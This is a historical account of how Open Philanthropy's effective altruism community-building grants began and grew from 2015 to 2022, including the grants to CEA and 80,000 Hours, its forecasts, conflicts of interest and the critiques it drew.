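# How Open Philanthropy's Longtermist Effective Altruism Community Growth Program Began and Developed, 2015 to 2023

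## Why Open Philanthropy first declined to fund effective altruism groups, and what changed by 2017

Since 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco, has funded work to build the effective altruism movement. People in effective altruism (EA) use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. Some hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In practice, this often means reducing risks of extinction or civilizational collapse. The grants grew into a program that Open Philanthropy called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" and renamed Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building in 2023. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of severe harm on a global scale, such as from advanced AI or an engineered pandemic.

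Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy started inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to recommend evidence-backed charities to donors of all sizes. In 2011 GiveWell set up a research arm, GiveWell Labs, to consider giving opportunities of any form in any sector, with Good Ventures as its partner. The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that the name was only a brand at that point, and that the staff still formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures.

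Open Philanthropy legally separated from GiveWell on June 1, 2017. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) gave two main reasons. The teams used very different criteria, and Open Philanthropy's more debatable choices could damage GiveWell's reputation for thorough, uncontroversial work. The new company's staff recommended grants, which Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund paid. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures."

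The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and 80,000 Hours recur throughout the program's history. CEA works to build and support the EA community, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* grant entry. 80,000 Hours promotes helping the world through one's career and advises people on what work to choose, according to the post *Four focus areas of effective altruism*.

### The case against, October 2015

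On October 28, 2015, Open Philanthropy published a post by Karnofsky titled *Why the Open Philanthropy Project isn't currently funding organizations focused on promoting effective altruism*. The post covered groups that spread the general ideas of the movement, but not groups that work on global catastrophic risks, even those that consider themselves part of EA. This distinction mattered a year later, when Open Philanthropy had to classify its grants. Karnofsky wrote that declining to fund groups that promote EA did not imply a negative judgment of them. Open Philanthropy had made one small grant of this kind, had not studied the field closely and was "generally agnostic" about it. He encouraged donors who knew the groups well to support them.

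He began by explaining that Open Philanthropy chose a small number of focus areas and made one staff member responsible for knowing the people, the literature and the other funders in each. Staff could judge a new proposal quickly inside a focus area, but a one-off grant outside it took much of the study that a new cause would take, for only one grant. EA groups required less of this study because staff already had strong connections in the community, but other difficulties were greater. Donors there gave unusual weight to Open Philanthropy's opinions, so they might read a grant as an endorsement and the lack of one as a rejection. If the choices looked arbitrary, people who had been honest peers might start working out how to please a funder.

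The remaining option was to make EA a focus area, but staff time was an obstacle. Open Philanthropy covered land use reform and immigration policy with a small part of one person's time, because both were small fields and someone on staff already followed US policy. Far more people and groups in EA were looking for money. Karnofsky could picture only a few people leading the work, all of whom could do many other jobs, and he doubted that a job search would turn up others. Assigning senior generalists to EA would substantially slow work on another broad category, such as scientific research. Three weeks later, Karnofsky (2015) cited the same priority in *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be Recommending More/Larger Grants?* to explain Open Philanthropy's modest giving overall, saying that it preferred to build capacity for the time being.

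Funding EA groups would also require unusual care because of Open Philanthropy's ties to GiveWell and the EA community. To some people, promoting EA largely meant promoting GiveWell's and Open Philanthropy's recommendations. A group that promoted them would help GiveWell whether or not it helped the world, and Open Philanthropy staff would have to work hard to distinguish the two. Their funding might push the movement toward GiveWell, or look to outsiders like self-promotion. Their recruits, friends and critics also came from this community, which made any dispute over funding more damaging.

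Karnofsky also did not want to amplify some messages associated with EA while the movement was young. When readers asked which ones, he gave examples in a November 2 comment, speaking only for himself. He disliked treating altruism as an obligation, as in the claim that the arts are a waste while people are suffering. He also disliked overconfidence, and cited the line "Global poverty is a rounding error compared to other causes." He noted that these risks were reasons why funding EA groups properly would take a lot of time, not arguments against funding them.

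Karnofsky also doubted that the field needed Open Philanthropy. Most EA groups had raised reasonable sums for their stage of development and had generally hit their funding targets, although he warned that groups often set targets based on what they think they can get. A number of well-informed donors already spent substantial time with these groups. He thought Open Philanthropy, whose distinctive skill was choosing causes, could do more for EA by turning the EA framework into concrete recommendations, much as scientists refine a theory by using it to make predictions. Once it knew which causes most needed additional effective altruists, it would also better understand what they could contribute.

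A smaller worry was that Open Philanthropy's funding might displace other donors. EA donors tend to ask whether someone else would fund a project if they did not. If Open Philanthropy came in, some might hold back, and the groups would then rely on fewer donors.

He said Open Philanthropy would still make any grant that seemed outstanding enough to outweigh all these concerns. It would reconsider its position as its staff grew and as the field offered more opportunities, especially pressing gaps that nobody was filling. It was also already looking for a way to work on EA that took less staff time, and finding one could change his mind too.

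### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Open Philanthropy soon reconsidered its refusal. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky reported that the team had roughly doubled in a year and would concentrate on making grants. He saw a "strong possibility" of grants to help the EA community grow. Nick Beckstead, who had joined at about the start of 2015, would lead the work. He had strong connections in the community and had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research center that studied existential risks.

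Karnofsky (2016) gave the public explanation on September 6, 2016, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, which summarized a longer personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. His old doubts were about the people he had met from 2007 onward around *Overcoming Bias* and *Less Wrong*, two blogs about rationality, rather than those he knew as GiveWell donors. He liked how they talked and spent his own time getting to know them, but he saw no impressive accomplishments and thought them worse than most at running organizations. Their projects were hugely ambitious and offered few chances to learn from results. They also used simple logic to reach startling conclusions without much investigation. His example was an essay of about five pages by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which concludes that utilitarians should in effect aim to minimize existential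 risk. Friends on whom Karnofsky tried such arguments found them crazy in a way that was hard to refute.

Risk from advanced AI was the leading case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that came out of this circle, had long warned that a very powerful AI system might pursue goals that conflicted with human values. Karnofsky had reasoned that if few experts endorsed the warning, they probably had strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and came to think that their colleagues mostly had no such arguments and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made a case close to MIRI's. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it won a good deal of praise, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real.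 Reports from a conference in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that he had been wrong about hidden counterarguments, and he came to see a concern he had thought strange as early insight.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Between 2013 and 2015, Open Philanthropy had compared causes by importance, tractability and how much others neglected them. Most of the causes that excited people in EA, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity, rated as outstanding. EA groups had also attracted people more successfully than he expected, and he had seen some of the effects directly, including more attention, more donors and strong job candidates for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. He now regarded the community as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group." He disclosed that he shared a house with Beckstead, and said his changing social circle was a real but relatively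 minor influence.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his own shift from "skeptic" to "advocate" was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on the work. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave heavy weight to the judgment of its leaders and program officers, and he compared it to a hedge fund or venture capital firm, where a change in the leaders' worldview can change the investments. He had also come to believe that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is give open-ended support to people and communities that share the philanthropist's values. He cited the rise of the conservative legal movement in the United States as an example.

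Karnofsky's better opinion of the community cannot fully explain why he declined in October and was planning grants for the following year. He already took AI risk seriously by early 2015, and Open Philanthropy had done much of its comparison of causes before he wrote the October post, although his estimate of the AI cause kept rising through 2015. He also said that staff time had been a major concern, and that he had since become convinced Beckstead could do the job with relatively little of it. This was one of the conditions he had set in October, and it may explain the timing better than his change of opinion does.

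### The first grants

Open Philanthropy made its first two EA grants of 2016 in May and July, before the September essay appeared, according to the award dates in Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* entries.

In May, Open Philanthropy gave $304,000 over two years to the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a two-week camp for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. It thought highly of several instructors and hoped that some students would become interested in EA and AI risk. In July, it gave $1,035,000 over two years to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on avoiding cognitive biases and also handled SPARC's finances. Open Philanthropy thought CFAR's management and operations fell below its usual standard. It funded CFAR anyway, mainly because the workshops seemed to have steered talented people toward causes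 such as AI risk, and because the money might help CFAR fix its weaknesses.

In September, Open Philanthropy made a third grant, of $1,032,947 over two years, to Founders Pledge, a new London organization that asks technology entrepreneurs to promise to give charity at least 2% of what they make when they sell their companies. Open Philanthropy intended the money to help Founders Pledge expand into Germany, France and Sweden and hire a developer.

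In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported totals of about $1 million for Founders Pledge and $1.4 million for SPARC and CFAR. The individual SPARC and CFAR grants add up to slightly less, $1,339,000. Funding for all three was roughly 2% of the more than $100 million that Open Philanthropy recommended that year, while biosecurity received about $21 million.

The EA total leaves out grants to two organizations close to the movement. Karnofsky counted $500,000 for MIRI and about $2 million for FHI under AI risk, which was already a focus area and was the main work of both organizations. This fitted the distinction he had drawn in 2015 between groups that promote EA and groups that work on catastrophic risks. The distinction was not always clear, since Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of the EA community and credited it with substantial early support for both CFAR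 and SPARC. Its strong reservations were about MIRI's technical research, and because of them it decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the FHI grant as "also relevant" to its interest in growing the EA community.

In the same annual review, Karnofsky wrote of effective altruism, "We now consider this to be among our focus areas," but the commitment was limited. He listed it apart from the four major areas with full-time staff, and Beckstead, whose title was Program Officer for Scientific Research, also spent significant time on AI risk. Karnofsky believed that once Open Philanthropy made the grants it was preparing for CEA and 80,000 Hours, it would have covered most of the major opportunities, and Beckstead would mainly maintain relationships and watch for new ones. As late as August 2018, Open Philanthropy's *Current Priorities*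 (2018) listed the work under "Other areas", outside the section on global catastrophic risks.

### Which of the 2015 objections still stood

The objection about staff time had the clearest answer, because the team had grown and Beckstead already knew the field. But Karnofsky published no estimate of the hours involved, and a "relatively low" time commitment is hard to reconcile with the close engagement he had said EA would require. Open Philanthropy had also chosen its causes first, as he had wanted. By 2016 it wanted more people working on AI risk, and it could judge CFAR by whether it supplied them.

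Making EA a focus area answered the objection to one-off grants, at least formally, but the risk of sending confusing signals remained. When Open Philanthropy announced the CFAR grant, it asked readers not to draw strong conclusions from it about other groups in the field, because the order of grants depended partly on when each group needed a decision.

Whether other donors could provide enough money varied by group. CFAR's fundraiser in the winter of 2015 had gone relatively poorly and left it with very small reserves, and Open Philanthropy thought other donors were unlikely to pay for CFAR's improvements on that scale. SPARC expected to have trouble raising enough from companies. These were the kind of funding gaps Karnofsky had asked to hear about, but they did not show that the field as a whole was short of money. He did not return to that question, or to the fear of displacing other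 donors, in the 2016 essay or its longer companion.

He still had "concerns and objections" about many ideas associated with EA and about some of its people and organizations, and he thought it was far from settled how much EA groups had accomplished. But he had come to think that the benefits of funding them outweighed the risk.

Karnofsky's new reasons did not address the conflict of interest, and one of them made it worse. In 2015 he had warned that Open Philanthropy might favor groups because they were good for GiveWell and for itself. In 2016 he counted donors and job candidates for both organizations among the evidence that EA groups were succeeding. These people may well have been a sign of wider success, but they were also the private benefit he had warned about. In June 2017 the two organizations separated their finances and brands, which removed part of the problem. However, Karnofsky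 and Tuna stayed on GiveWell's board, and Open Philanthropy still stood to gain from a movement that sent it recruits and spread its ideas.

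## The first large grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, 2017 and 2018

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.5 million for CEA and $1.125 million for 80,000 Hours. Nick Beckstead investigated both grants, which were for general support, so the organizations could spend them on any of their work. Together they came to $3.625 million, compared with about $2.4 million for all of Open Philanthropy's EA grants in 2016. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put the 2017 total for effective altruism at about $7.5 million, so the two grants made up almost half of it. The area was still small by Open Philanthropy's standards. Work on AI risk received about $40 million that year, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI research organization.

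### The case for funding CEA

CEA planned to hire staff, raise salaries that Open Philanthropy considered low, and spend more on local groups and on its conferences, EA Global and the smaller EAGx events. It expected to pass on about half of the money to local groups and through EA Grants, a new scheme that offered individuals up to £100,000 for projects. By December 2017, CEA had allocated £370,000 to 21 projects and given local groups $40,000, together about a fifth of the grant.

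CEA also expected some of its largest donors to give less now that its funding gap was smaller, so the $2.5 million would increase its funds that year by only $1.5 million. Karnofsky had worried in 2015 about displacing other donors. Open Philanthropy was less concerned about this than usual because most of CEA's other funders were individuals whose values it expected to be close to its own.

Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)*, published in August 2017, relied heavily on the record of Giving What We Can, a CEA project whose members promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. By April 2017, members had pledged to give about $1.4 billion over their careers. Open Philanthropy expected them to give only a fraction of this. It roughly estimated that the pledges would lead to at least $150 million in donations that would not have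 happened without CEA, and called this a relatively low-end figure. CEA had spent less than $5 million in total, so the estimate implies at least $30 in extra donations for every dollar spent.

The $150 million is about 11% of the sum pledged. It depends on assumptions about how much of their pledges members will pay and how much of that money they would not have given anyway. CEA had published some evidence on the second assumption in *Fundraising for 2017*, where it reported that members gave $6.9 million in 2015 and estimated, from what members told it, that 36% of this was due to CEA. At that rate, members would have to pay about 30% of what they had pledged to produce $150 million in extra donations. If only 10% of their giving was extra, the same payments would produce $42 million, still more than eight times what CEA had spent.

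The estimate could therefore be much too high and CEA would still have raised more than it cost. But most of the estimated return came from donations expected in the future. CEA had influenced nearly $23 million in donations so far. If 36% of that would not have been given otherwise, CEA had raised about $8 million more for charities on spending of up to $5 million. The rest of the return depended on members donating as promised for decades, and on counting a donation made in 2050 as equal to one made in 2017.

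The $1.4 billion total is also uncertain. CEA's figures for the end of November 2016 add up to about $842 million from some 2,200 members. Five months later the total was two-thirds higher, although membership had risen only to about 2,500. A few very wealthy people may have joined, or CEA may have changed how it valued pledges. If the lower total was more accurate, about 18% of it would have to become extra donations to reach $150 million.

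Open Philanthropy also credited CEA with bringing talented people into the community. Beckstead believed that a large majority of the money and talent CEA had attracted was going to much more impactful projects than it otherwise would have. He based this on surveys of pledgers, conversations with people who had joined the community, and a general assumption that thoughtful people who change their plans after hearing reasonable arguments usually change them for the better. That assumption is hard to test, and it favors any group that persuades people. Open Philanthropy thought additional money would probably achieve somewhat less per dollar than CEA's past spending had, which mattered because the grant was worth more than half of everything CEA had ever spent.

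### Open Philanthropy's reservations and CEA's reply

Some Open Philanthropy staff had attended EA Global in 2015 and 2016. They thought CEA could have organized the conferences better and that it sometimes put prestige and popularity ahead of intellectual content. Open Philanthropy also believed CEA had made missteps in public relations and marketed itself too aggressively, and it had doubts about the value of CEA's research.

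CEA replied in *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (August 17, 2017) and accepted most of the criticism. One person had been managing all three of the year's conferences with occasional help, and CEA said it would hire another. It had closed several research projects, including Giving What We Can's charity research and its policy research, and the remaining researchers would advise CEA's managers and write an online guide to effective altruism.

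After complaints about how it promoted the 2016 conference, CEA had cut back heavily on marketing, and applications for the Boston and San Francisco conferences fell. It now thought it had overcorrected and planned to publicize its conferences much more than it had the Boston one, while trying not to be pushy. CEA described a similar difficulty with its pledge emails, which had led directly to 44 pledges but may have annoyed other readers or hurried some people into a lifelong commitment.

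### The case for funding 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours planned to hire four junior staff and raise salaries by about 30% to match those at similar organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had recently moved. It also budgeted $125,000 for marketing in the first year and about $375,000 in the second. Open Philanthropy would release the second year's marketing money only if the first year's results were favorable.

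80,000 Hours judged its work by counting "significant plan changes." It recorded one when someone reported changing their career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. According to 80,000 Hours (2016), it began rating these changes in October 2015 to make it harder to show growth by adding many small ones. A change rated 1 was meant to be worth about as much as a Giving What We Can pledge, while smaller changes counted as 0.1 and larger ones as 10. The weighted total is the number of impact-adjusted significant plan changes, or IASPCs.

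Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that 80,000 Hours had counted about 1,500 IASPCs between its founding in 2011 and November 2016, about 900 of them in 2016. 80,000 Hours' staff said it had spent an average of £472 on each, or about $590 at the exchange rate in CEA's accounts. Beckstead was fairly confident that at least half of the IASPCs were meaningful and valuable. Among those, he agreed with most of the 1 ratings but would have valued the 10s somewhat more and the 0.1s somewhat less.

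If the other half were worth nothing, the average cost would double to £944, or about $1,180. This was still below the $2,000 per pledge that Beckstead used in his forecasts about several CEA projects. But Open Philanthropy thought a significant portion of the IASPCs came from people who would have made similar changes at around the same time because of other parts of the EA community. It is unclear whether Beckstead had already excluded these people from the half he trusted. If he had not, each change that 80,000 Hours caused cost more.

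The count depended largely on what people reported about themselves through 80,000 Hours' online tools, workshops, coaching, surveys and emails. It also overlapped with CEA's count. 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* says the organisation emailed Giving What We Can members who had heard of the pledge through its work and asked whether that work had led them to pledge. About 10% of 80,000 Hours' 2016 total came from Giving What We Can, so some of the same pledges supported the case for both grants.

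Beckstead's team had followed 80,000 Hours for several years, spot-checked its records of plan changes and discussed them with its chief executive. Open Philanthropy found some of the documents "salesy" and thought they gave 80,000 Hours too much credit. It also thought 80,000 Hours had understated what the rest of the EA community contributed, and that many of the organization's biggest successes came from networking that would be hard to scale up. Beckstead was also unsure how the cost of future plan changes would compare with the historical average, but he still expected a good return.

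### How the forecasts turned out

Open Philanthropy published forecasts with both grants. The outcomes below come mainly from *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017) and 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017).

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can has fewer than 3,500 members on January 1, 2018 | 7% | Probably yes: about 3,278 on December 18 |
| It has 3,500 to 5,000 members | 71% | Probably no |
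| It has 5,000 to 7,500 members | 17% | No |
| It has more than 7,500 members | 5% | No |
| By November 2017, CEA gives compelling evidence that its book giveaway produces a pledge for under $2,000 | 60% | No cost per pledge in CEA's review |
| The same for EAGx events | 30% | No cost per pledge in CEA's review |
| The same for standard marketing | 65% | No cost per pledge in CEA's review |
| Beckstead considers EA Global 2017 better executed than EA Global 2016 | 70% | Unknown |
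| Beckstead considers university groups on cause prioritization a cost-effective way to find talent | 70% | Unknown |
| Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy analyst, thinks CEA's support for student groups has improved | 75% | Unknown |
| 80,000 Hours claims at least 1,500 IASPCs in 2017 | 66% | No on the original scale (1,205), yes on a new one (about 2,400) |
| It claims at least 2,400 IASPCs | 33% | No on the original scale, borderline on the new one |
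| It hires at least two staff in 2017 | 60% | Probably yes |
| It raises at least $750,000 from others by February 1, 2017 | 70% | Yes: about $1 million over the previous year |
| It raises at least $1,250,000 from others by then | 35% | No |

Beckstead's membership forecast was probably wrong, and it was his most important forecast for CEA because pledges made up so much of the case for the grant. Giving What We Can would have needed 222 more members in the last two weeks of December to reach 3,500. CEA's figures imply that it gained about 120 in the same two weeks of 2016. CEA said growth had slowed because it now stressed how serious the pledge was, instead of recruiting as many people as possible. It was also responding to complaints about pushy marketing, including Open Philanthropy's, so the number may have been low partly because CEA did what its funder wanted.

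There is less evidence on the conferences. Beckstead got the impression from attendees that the Boston event was an improvement. CEA held three EA Global conferences with over 1,600 attendees in total, but changed its survey questions between them, which made the conferences harder to compare.

The accuracy of the plan change forecasts depends on which scale one uses. When Open Philanthropy made them in December 2016, 80,000 Hours was recording about 150 IASPCs a month, so 1,500 in a year would have been a slight slowdown. It recorded 1,205 in the twelve months to November 2017. During the year, 80,000 Hours dropped its target of tripling the total, replaced workshops with individual coaching and concentrated on changes rated 10, which rose from 19 to 50. It also added ratings of 100 and 1,000 because it decided its top rating was too coarse. This roughly doubled the year's total to 2,400,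 but most of the increase came from one person's plan change, rated 1,000. The original scale is the fairer test, since Open Philanthropy used it to make the forecasts. On that scale, Open Philanthropy had given the actual outcome a probability above 50% in four of its five forecasts about 80,000 Hours.

These totals are weak evidence of what the 2017 grant achieved. 80,000 Hours estimated that people took about two years on average between first engaging with its website and reporting a change rated 10, so most of the successes it counted in 2017 probably began before Open Philanthropy funded it. 80,000 Hours also used the money more slowly than planned. It spent under $20,000 on marketing through November. It listed three full-time hires in the summary of its review, but wrote elsewhere in the review that it had hired only one full-time staff member, toward the end of the year.

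### The 2018 renewals

Open Philanthropy had set different rules for renewing the two grants. It planned to give CEA between $1.25 million and $2.5 million in the second year, depending on how CEA's projects went, and to provide less than half of CEA's total budget. When it funded OpenAI, it had explained that it was generally cautious about providing most of a group's money because the group might come to depend on it and answer mainly to it.

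Beckstead planned to make his recommendation on CEA around mid-November 2017. The renewal came in June 2018, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2019)*. It was for £2 million ($2,688,000), slightly more than the top of the planned range. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy did not explain the amount, mention the 50% limit, or publish scores for the 2017 forecasts. It said it had collected updates from CEA and reported them internally, and would prioritize publishing lessons that were especially informative or unusually clear.

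The stated purpose had also changed, from growing the EA community in 2017 to growing "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction." CEA had moved in a similar direction, writing in December 2017 that improving the long-term future was probably the best way to help others. In March 2018 it had also received $5 million for a new discretionary fund, a grant that Karnofsky investigated, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund*. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's share of CEA's budget stayed below half with this grant included.

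Open Philanthropy had promised 80,000 Hours the smallest of three amounts: $1.25 million, whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, or the sum that would bring its bank balance to $3.75 million. Open Philanthropy expected this to be between $750,000 and $1.25 million. 80,000 Hours expected to end 2017 with about $1.37 million in cash, about $2.4 million short of $3.75 million. The amount raised from other donors was the smallest of the three, so Open Philanthropy recommended $510,000.

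This figure was low because 80,000 Hours needed less money, not because Open Philanthropy had lost confidence in it. The previous fundraising round, which included the earlier Open Philanthropy grant, had raised enough for 80,000 Hours to stop fundraising during 2017. Because it then spent less than it had budgeted for expansion, it needed only $1.02 million in the next round. It expected Open Philanthropy to provide 33% to 50% of this and asked other donors to match the grant. The $510,000 was half of the target, which suggests that the rule worked in practice as a one-for-one match.

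### Beckstead's role as a CEA trustee

When CEA announced its 2017 grant, it disclosed that Beckstead was one of its trustees. Open Philanthropy's own write-up named him as the grant's investigator and relied on his judgment throughout, but did not mention in its main text that he was a trustee. The two roles can conflict, because a trustee is supposed to look after the charity's interests, while a grant investigator has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The omission is hard to justify, given how much Karnofsky had written about conflicts of interest in 2015.

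The conflict of interest extended to 80,000 Hours, which was legally part of CEA although it ran largely independently. Open Philanthropy did not mention Beckstead's trusteeship in the main text of the 80,000 Hours write-up either. Two of the CEA forecasts also depended on what Beckstead would think a year later.

CEA did, however, disclose the role on the day Open Philanthropy announced the grant, and had disclosed it earlier that year in another context. Beckstead's closeness to these groups also helped him evaluate them quickly. Other staff wrote both pages, which contain pointed criticism, although Beckstead and the grantees' staff reviewed them before publication. Open Philanthropy later relied less on a single investigator, and from 2019 a committee set the size of many of these grants.

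### Ben Hoffman's criticism

In April 2017, Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, published *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, after Open Philanthropy had awarded the two grants but before it published its reasons for them. He mainly criticized the OpenAI grant and EA Funds, a CEA service that let donors hand their giving decisions to expert managers.

Hoffman argued that EA organizations were using people's trust in them as evidence that they deserved more trust. GiveWell had estimated how much good its recommended charities would do, but it measured its own impact by website visits and the money people gave on its advice. As far as he could tell, nobody had checked whether the promised benefits arrived. His example was VillageReach, a health charity that GiveWell had once ranked first. GiveWell told him it had since found problems with the program and reasons to doubt its original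 conclusion, but it still counted donations to VillageReach in its published impact figures. In his view, Open Philanthropy had then built on GiveWell's reputation to make grants whose results were much harder to check, and had now paid for a seat on OpenAI's board, assuming that Karnofsky's judgment would improve it.

Hoffman wrote that CEA was extending this trust further. The managers of its four funds all worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Beckstead ran two of the funds, including the movement-building fund, which could give money to CEA. CEA had said in its launch announcement that he was a trustee. Hoffman thought well of Beckstead and was happy for donors to rely on him, provided someone had argued openly for doing so. He objected to drawing people in with carefully measured work on global poverty and then asking them to trust insiders with more speculative causes. He wanted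 organizations to keep to narrow projects that they could defend directly, check their results before expanding, and give more responsibility to outsiders.

Several people replied on the EA Forum, an online discussion site. One commenter argued that GiveWell had earned its credibility by publishing its reasoning, which let readers judge whether it made better decisions than they would, but agreed that GiveWell should review more of its past recommendations. Hoffman answered that making work easy to audit is different from auditing it. Another reader defended GiveWell's decision not to analyze malaria rates where one of its charities distributed bed nets, arguing that so many other things affect those rates that the analysis would add little to what randomized trials had already shown.

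Kerry Vaughan of CEA replied that the fund pages listed Beckstead's past grants and writings, and that CEA had made the case for trusting him. Hoffman agreed that the pages were clear, but thought people attracted by EA's emphasis on evidence would still not expect such a fund. They also disagreed about EA Global 2015, where nothing else was scheduled during a panel on AI risk that included Elon Musk. Vaughan said the organizers had correctly expected little demand for an alternative, and denied that they were trying to steer attendees toward AI.

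Hoffman did not discuss the March grants to CEA and 80,000 Hours, but his criticism applies to them quite well. Pledges and plan changes mostly show how many people accept EA's advice, and the value of both depends on whether that advice is good. Open Philanthropy was more careful than his account suggests, since it discounted the pledges by almost nine-tenths, questioned 80,000 Hours' claims and wrote down forecasts that could prove it wrong. But Hoffman particularly stressed checking forecasts against results, which Open Philanthropy did not do publicly when it renewed either grant.

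## Staff, committee decisions and rising spending, 2018 to early 2022

In early 2018 Beckstead was still running the program with only part of his time. Nicole Ross worked with him as a co-investigator that year. She later went to work for one of the program's largest grantees, and by February 2024 she was head of community health at CEA, according to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* (2024).

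Claire Zabel, a former GiveWell research analyst, then took over from Beckstead. She dated the handover to early 2019 in a March 2022 post on the EA Forum, but Coefficient Giving's staff page, *Claire Zabel*, lists her as running the team from 2018 to 2024. Both dates could be right if the handover was gradual. The later date fits better with changes to CEA's board, which Beckstead left on April 2, 2019, and Zabel joined on July 18, according to the UK company register (Companies House, *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)*). Zabel also oversaw Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work in 2018 and 2019, so she probably did not work on the program full-time at first.

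Bastian Stern and Eli Rose were working with her by 2020, and Asya Bergal joined in 2021. Bergal's EA Forum profile describes a job split equally between AI and community building. Bergal also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, which belonged to the same charity as CEA.

### The Committee for Effective Altruism Support

As its grantees grew, Open Philanthropy found it hard to decide how much to give each one. It also thought it was not overseeing them closely enough, given how much of their money it provided. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes an experiment in which a small committee would set the size of several of its largest EA grants. The unnamed members were Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisors who knew the organizations well.

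The members read written materials that the organizations sent in, then met to discuss them, including how much more money each organization could use well. Each member divided a fixed budget among the grantees and could save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these allocations to get the final grants.

In this invented example, three members divide $10 million among three groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Saved |
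|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | $6 million | $3 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Second member | $5 million | $3 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Third member | $1 million | $3 million | $6 million | $0 |
| Average | $4 million | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million |

Two of the three members would give Group C nothing, so it would lose a majority vote. With averaging it gets $2 million, because one member strongly believes in it. Open Philanthropy gave this as its reason for averaging. It wanted decisions to depend less on one person's quirks, but a committee that needs agreement tends to drop unusual bets, and Open Philanthropy practiced "hits-based" giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few great successes. In effect, averaging gives each member an equal share of the budget to hand out. The drawback is that the final amount may be one nobody proposed, like Group C's $2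 million, so nobody in particular has to defend it.

Open Philanthropy also admitted that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated these organizations more deeply than it had. This supports Karnofsky's 2015 worry about endorsements and Hoffman's 2017 complaint about unchecked trust.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,756,250 for CEA, about 3% more than CEA received in 2018. Open Philanthropy's write-up named the committee as the grant investigator. CEA received further support in January 2020, and in 2021 the committee set two more grants to CEA, which Open Philanthropy says totaled $7.5 million.

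80,000 Hours received a two-year grant of $4,795,803 in February 2019, according to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* (2019). Per year, that was nearly five times the $510,000 granted in 2018. Good Ventures did not say whether the committee chose the amount, but Open Philanthropy attributed the next grant, of $3,457,284, to the committee.

The committee may have improved the decisions, but it left outsiders with less to examine. For both organizations, Open Philanthropy referred readers to its earlier write-ups for the arguments and attributed the amount to the members' combined judgment. It did not publish their individual allocations, so readers could not tell how closely the members had agreed on CEA's $7.5 million. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022, when two of its teams took over the work.

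### Spending from 2019 to March 2022

The program spent about $7.5 million in 2017. According to Zabel, it committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. When she wrote in March 2022, it had already committed over $65 million that year. She thought the program could double its giving several more times if it hired more strong grantmakers.

Some details of the 2022 grants were still undecided. A few unusually large grants accounted for much of the increase. Part of the money was for regranting programs, which still had to choose the final recipients and might later include it in their own reported totals.

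Zabel also warned against reading any of these sums as a measure of impact. Even among grants worth making, she thought the best tenth achieved at least ten times as much per dollar as the worst tenth. She reported the totals because they were easy to report and because she thought they mostly reflected real growth in projects.

A single grant could also change a year's total considerably. In November 2021 the team committed funding for Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, and this funding eventually came to about $23.2 million. If the 2021 total includes the full amount, the grant made up more than a third of it, and the team's other commitments grew from $26 million to about $37 million.

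### The March 2022 strategy

The team aimed to increase the number of people able and motivated to work on longtermist projects, and to support them. Zabel wrote that in the past she had mostly asked whether a proposed grant was good enough to fund. The team was now spending less time on this and more on creating new things to fund.

She gave several reasons. She had come to know the main grantees, and a funder learns much less from evaluating an organization for the fifth time than for the first. Research by her team suggested that earlier grants had brought in promising people at a reasonable rate. Much more money had also become available for longtermist work, and she suspected that other funders would give more if they saw clearer funding gaps.

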